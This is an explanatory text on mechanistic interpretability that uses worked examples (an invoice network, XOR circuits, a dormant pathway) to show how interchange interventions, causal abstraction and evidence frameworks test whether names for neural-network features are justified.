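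A feature with no subject can evidently still get a fluent label and a decent score. In the reference set, a rule based only on the automatic scores classified 58 per cent of the noisy features as well explained. The rule identified 10 per cent of the noisy features, while experts identified between 67 and 87 per cent.

People also make mistakes after reading a label. Two of the experts formed an idea from the passages before looking at the language models' proposed labels. The third looked at the labels first, initially rejected those of three features, and later accepted them after finding ways to make the passages fit. One of these labels was "missing", which the expert matched to the passages partly through the phrase "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues attribute the three reversals to anchoring on the proposed labels, and recommend that such tools show the passages first.

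## Testing a name by intervention and replacement

Steering a feature shows roughly which way it pushes the output. Researchers can run a stricter test if they write the feature's name as a variable in a small algorithm. The algorithm then predicts specifically what the network will output when they change the component that supposedly holds the variable.

### A swap in the invoice network

Suppose a network takes an invoice x, a payment y and a fee f. It uses the two neurons ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), and outputs |x − y| + f. A researcher has studied it only on records in which the invoice and the payment either match or differ by 4. Two names for the pair of neurons fit everything she has seen:

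- "Absolute difference": the pair holds D = |x − y|, and the output is D + f.
- "Are they unequal?": the pair holds U, which is 1 if x and y differ and 0 if they match, and the output is 4U + f.

She tests the names with an interchange intervention. She runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the two neurons' activations from the source run into the base run, and lets the network finish its calculation. She copies the value of D or U in each algorithm in the same way and compares the outputs. In the table, the base input is x = 5, y = 5 and f = 1, which normally gives an output of 1.

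| Source x and y | Activations copied | Network's output | Prediction from "absolute difference" | Prediction from "are they unequal?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 and 3 | 4 and 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 and 4 | 2 and 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The predictions differ only when the gap is 2, and then "absolute difference" is right. Researchers summarise many such swaps as interchange-intervention accuracy:

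$$\text{IIA}=\frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output}}{\text{swaps tested}}$$

On the original records, both names have an IIA of 1. If source inputs with gaps of 0, 2 and 4 are equally common, "are they unequal?" scores 0.67. If only one source in a hundred has a gap of 2, it scores 0.99, although it is just as wrong about that gap. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes such scores as averages over a chosen population of tests, so to interpret a score, a reader has to know how the researchers chose the swaps.

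The researcher could have found this mistake without a swap, by giving the network an invoice of 6 and a payment of 4. But a swap is essential for distinguishing two networks that give the same output for every input. For example, the sign-correcting network, which computes 2 ReLU(x − y) + (y − x), always gives the same output as the original. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network finds the excess of x over y and the excess of y over x, then adds them. Ignoring the fee, if we run the network on the base input x = 3, y = 7 and copy in only the activation of ReLU(x − y) from the source input x = 7, y = 3, that activation becomes 4. Under this hypothesis, the output should be 4 + 4 = 8. The original network does output 8, but the sign-correcting one outputs 2 × 4 + 4 = 12.

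Researchers can also replace a component with values calculated from its name, as Nanda and colleagues did when they substituted formulas for the neurons of their modular-addition network. This tests whether the name is precise enough to stand in for the component. Replacing the invoice neurons with the rule "4 if unequal, otherwise 0" keeps the output right for gaps of 0 and 4 but makes it 2 too high for a gap of 2. However, a table listing the component's output for every input would also pass the test, even though it would be a poor description.

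### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues use the theory of causal abstraction to state what a network and an algorithm must have in common. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Another map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The translation is exact if, for every intervention i in the chosen set,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

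L is the network, H is the algorithm, and Run gives the values of all the variables after the calculation. The equation means that changing the network and translating the result gives the same values as translating the change and running the algorithm with it. An IIA score covers a sample of these cases and is usually based only on the outputs.

Whether a name passes the test depends partly on how later components use the result, because an abstraction can ignore differences that have no effect on what follows. If the invoice network used |x − y| only to raise an alarm when it was above zero, gaps of 2 and 4 would have the same effect. "Are they unequal?" would then be a correct name for the pair of neurons, even though the neurons and their activations had not changed. Geiger and colleagues give the same pair a coarser label like this in their matching task, where every input is 0 or 1,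 so the distance is too.

Geiger and colleagues argue that causal abstraction underpins computational explanation in general. They propose the principle "no computation without abstraction" in reply to philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who had objected that almost any object computes almost anything. Under this principle, a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a one-to-one redescription of the system's states, such as a rotation. An explanation must then be right about what would happen if parts of the system changed, as well as about what normally happens.

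They extend the argument to content, meaning what an internal state represents. In one version of the matching task, a child sees two faces, and an internal state corresponds to the variable "these faces have the same expression". If the inputs already stand for faces and the output for an answer, the state can get its content from its causal role between them. The state can also misrepresent the faces. If an experimenter sets the variable to "different" when both faces are smiling, the final answer should be wrong in the way the algorithm predicts.

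This gives task-level labels some support, but that support depends on what the inputs already stand for. Interchange interventions can show that the invoice pair holds a difference and that a later step adds f to it, but not that the difference concerns money.

The one-to-one redescriptions make the principle less strict than it sounds. Geiger and colleagues give an example of a matching circuit with two internal parts. One checks whether the first two items match, and the other works out the final answer directly from all four items and sends it to the output. No part checks the second pair separately, but that pair matches exactly when the two parts have the same value. Redescribed using this relationship, the circuit counts as checking each pair separately and comparing the results. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the redescription for explaining a fixed behaviour, but they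 acknowledge that many people would deny that the circuit really works this way.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) tested how many explanations can pass the usual tests on one network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

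| A | B | At least one | Not both | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm checks whether "at least one" and "not both" are true. The other checks whether "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true, which is how the invoice network works when its inputs are 0 or 1. The algorithms always give the same answer, but they imply different names for the neurons.

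Méloux and colleagues first listed every sub-network that gave the right answers by itself and looked for logic gates that matched its neurons' activations. They found 85 sub-networks with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. They didn't count interpretations that merely swapped 0 and 1, the kind of change that makes the same electronic gate compute AND or OR. They then started from the two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their variables. Both algorithms had mappings with a perfect IIA, and there were 159 such mappings after they left out any that a more inclusive mapping covered.

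Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping.

These counts overstate the problem for real networks in some respects. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small random noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell as they trained networks on more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. Running a sub-network by itself also shows only that it could do the task, and the full network may rely on something else. But the ambiguity remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid sub-networks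 that could finish the calculation. *FlyHack* (2026) similarly found that, in a model of fly vision based on the wiring of a fly's brain, the circuits that passed its test varied with how the researchers divided the model into parts and which trained copy they examined.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. A name can be defended in a similar way if its rivals would make the same predictions in every experiment. "Absolute difference" and "are they unequal?" did not meet that standard, because their predictions matched only on the records that had been collected.

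Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help in choosing between explanations. Méloux and colleagues ask whether researchers should reject an entirely different account because it needs one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. It is also hard to prove that an explanation is the smallest. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that a single example proves that some circuit of a given size is sufficient, but proving that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out all the smaller ones. The indirect-object circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, and there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 25 heads from the 144.

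Testing on new data is more useful, because it can separate explanations that agreed on the old data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits researchers find depend strongly on the dataset they use and often fail to transfer. It proposes repeating the search on random subsets of the dataset to guarantee stability. This protects against accidents of sampling, but no subset of the original invoice records would contain a gap of 2. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud asks researchers to record a prediction before they generate the test data, and to test it outside the original distribution as well.

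### Mappings that do the computation

A search can find a mapping between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that algorithm. The simplest mappings match each variable to a separate group of neurons. Most researchers also allow linear mappings, which can match a variable to a direction in activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if mappings are unrestricted, then under fairly weak assumptions some mapping makes any network fit any algorithm. According to Geiger and colleagues' summary of these assumptions, the network must solve the task, have room for the algorithm's variables, and preserve nearly all the information about its input from layer to layer.

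A layer that preserves its input contains everything needed to calculate any variable. A sufficiently flexible mapping can recover the input from the activations, itself calculate the variable, and produce new activations that make the network give the required answer. The nonlinear probe for Othello could also have calculated its variable itself.

Sutter and colleagues also tried flexible mappings on untrained language models with random weights, and reached an IIA of 100 per cent on the indirect-object task. The mappings also matched that task's algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Earlier researchers, using simple mappings, had found that the first layer of a network for the matching task fitted their algorithms better than later layers. This difference disappeared with more powerful mappings, so a claim about where a variable is located can also depend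 on the mapping.

An obvious response is to allow only linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues support this restriction because a name should help people predict what a network does on new inputs, and a mapping close to how the network works is more likely to help. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

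Linear mappings may also miss real structure in a network. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store the items in a clearly nonlinear way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though some features in these models need several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of mapping a dilemma because linear mappings may be too restrictive, but nobody has a principled rule for how much nonlinearity to allow.

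Their experiments suggest a partial solution. As training progressed, the mappings needed for perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) became simpler. A researcher can therefore report how complex a mapping has to be. They can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network as a control, much as Hewitt and Liang used random tags for probes.

Geiger and colleagues also see a benefit in the theorem, which gives a recipe for controlling a network through the variables of any suitable algorithm. Control is part of what people want from an explanation. They concede that the required interventions may be too complicated for anyone to find or carry out. Even when somebody finds them, the recipe shows how the network could be made to follow an algorithm, while a reader who sees the name "subject detector" expects the network to detect subjects without intervention.

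### Waking a dormant path

Linear mappings can also mislead. According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention may activate a dormant pathway that plays no part in the network's normal calculation.

Suppose a network represents whether a subject is singular (−1) or plural (1). At one layer it has three activations:

- w carries the number of the subject, and the next layer uses it.
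- u also carries the number, but nothing uses it.
- v is always 0 on ordinary text, but the next layer would respond to it.

The output is w + 2v, and a positive output favours a plural verb. The base sentence is singular and the source is plural.

| What the researcher patches | w | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| w | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| u | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
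| v | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| The direction in which u and v rise together | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching that last direction sets u + v to its value in the source, which is 1, and leaves u − v at −1, so u = 0 and v = 1. The output changes as it would if the direction held the subject's number, so this direction has the same perfect IIA as w. But the network gets the number from w, which the patch did not change. The patch turned the unused information in u into activity in v.

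The table also suggests some checks. Patching u or v alone has no effect, so the result depends on combining them. The patched value of v never occurs on ordinary text, which is a reason for suspicion. These checks are harder in a large model, because a researcher who searches thousands of dimensions for the most effective direction doesn't know in advance which dimensions are dormant.

Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues defended the search method in 2024 by pointing out that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. The combined direction does work for someone who only wants to change the verb. The defence is weaker as a reason to name it the "number direction". Someone who relies on that name and monitors the activity of v on ordinary text will find nothing, and training that changes how the network uses w can alter its choice of verb without affecting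 the combined direction.

### Matching claims to evidence

Many of these mistakes come from claiming more than the experiment supports. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying claims with Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Level | Question about refusal | What the evidence does not establish |
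|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | That this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | That this is the only mechanism, or that it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On this particular prompt, would a different activation have caused a refusal? | That the same change would work on other prompts |

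Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state which hypotheses their tests could not separate. They compare these hypotheses to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a probe cannot separate full stops from plural subjects if the two always occur together in its training sentences.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They based the classification on common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely, so the figure does not show that half the findings are wrong.

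Joshi and colleagues' treatment of counterfactuals is more debatable. They write that counterfactual claims, including the claim that a component was necessary for a particular output, are mostly unverifiable without controlled supervision. But a researcher can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. The difficulty, which Joshi and colleagues also emphasise, is deciding what else to hold fixed. For example, whether the name movers in the indirect-object circuit were necessary depends on whether the backup heads are allowed to take over.

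*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks authors to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. An author using activation patching, for example, might have to assume that the effect did not travel through a dormant or parallel path.

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from 2026, lists the evidence required for each kind of claim. It extends Marr's three levels to seven "modes", mainly by dividing the implementational level into four.

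| Question | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| What problem does the network solve, and why is that the right problem? | An exact function, a reason for computing it, and errors mainly where the problem itself is ambiguous |
| By what steps does it solve it? | Interventions along the claimed paths, and steps that reproduce the behaviour by themselves |
| What information does it encode, and in what form? | Decoding that beats control tasks, plus interchange interventions if the network supposedly uses the information |
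| What does one component do to its input? | Numerical predictions tested on new inputs, and a formula that can replace the component |
| Which components feed which? | Interventions on the connections between them |
| How active is each component, and how often? | Statistics that are stable across samples from a stated collection of text |
| Which components are involved? | A larger effect from removing them than from removing random components |

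A mathematical-function name describes what one component does to its input. The framework's example is L10H7, the copy-suppression head, although ablating it only partly met the replacement requirement. A subject label such as "plural" describes what information a component encodes. Under the framework, this is a stronger claim, which requires proof that the component encodes a specific variable and does not just perform an operation.

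The list of evidence is useful, but the ranking is doubtful, because what a direction encodes and what operation a component performs are different claims, and neither includes the other. A probe and a set of swaps can show that a direction carries grammatical number even when nobody knows what operation any component performs, and we can't learn from a formula for L10H7 whether a direction elsewhere encodes number. The framework also treats a component's function as a matter of implementation, but on McClamrock's reading of Marr it is a computational question about that component.

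The framework is strictest about explanations of why a network computes something. Mechanistic Validity's *Computational Mode* argues that most published work on the indirect-object circuit describes the circuit's steps, but in language that suggests it also explains what problem the circuit solves and why. It accepts that kind of explanation for the circuit a model uses to complete phrases like "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. Researchers specified the function, explained why text normally puts the earlier year first, and tested 11 sentence patterns. The model's errors were mostly near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable years.

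The framework's home page names no author, institution or peer-reviewed paper, so the framework is best treated as a proposal that is not yet accepted. Its categories are also still changing, and its taxonomy, updated in May 2026, lists a different set of seven modes, including one for features that still hold when transferred to another model. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* gives the circuit for modular addition its highest rating, including for ruling out alternatives, but only for the small network it examines. Other networks learn the same sums by the pizza method, so a name taken from that circuit would have to pass the tests again before being applied to them.
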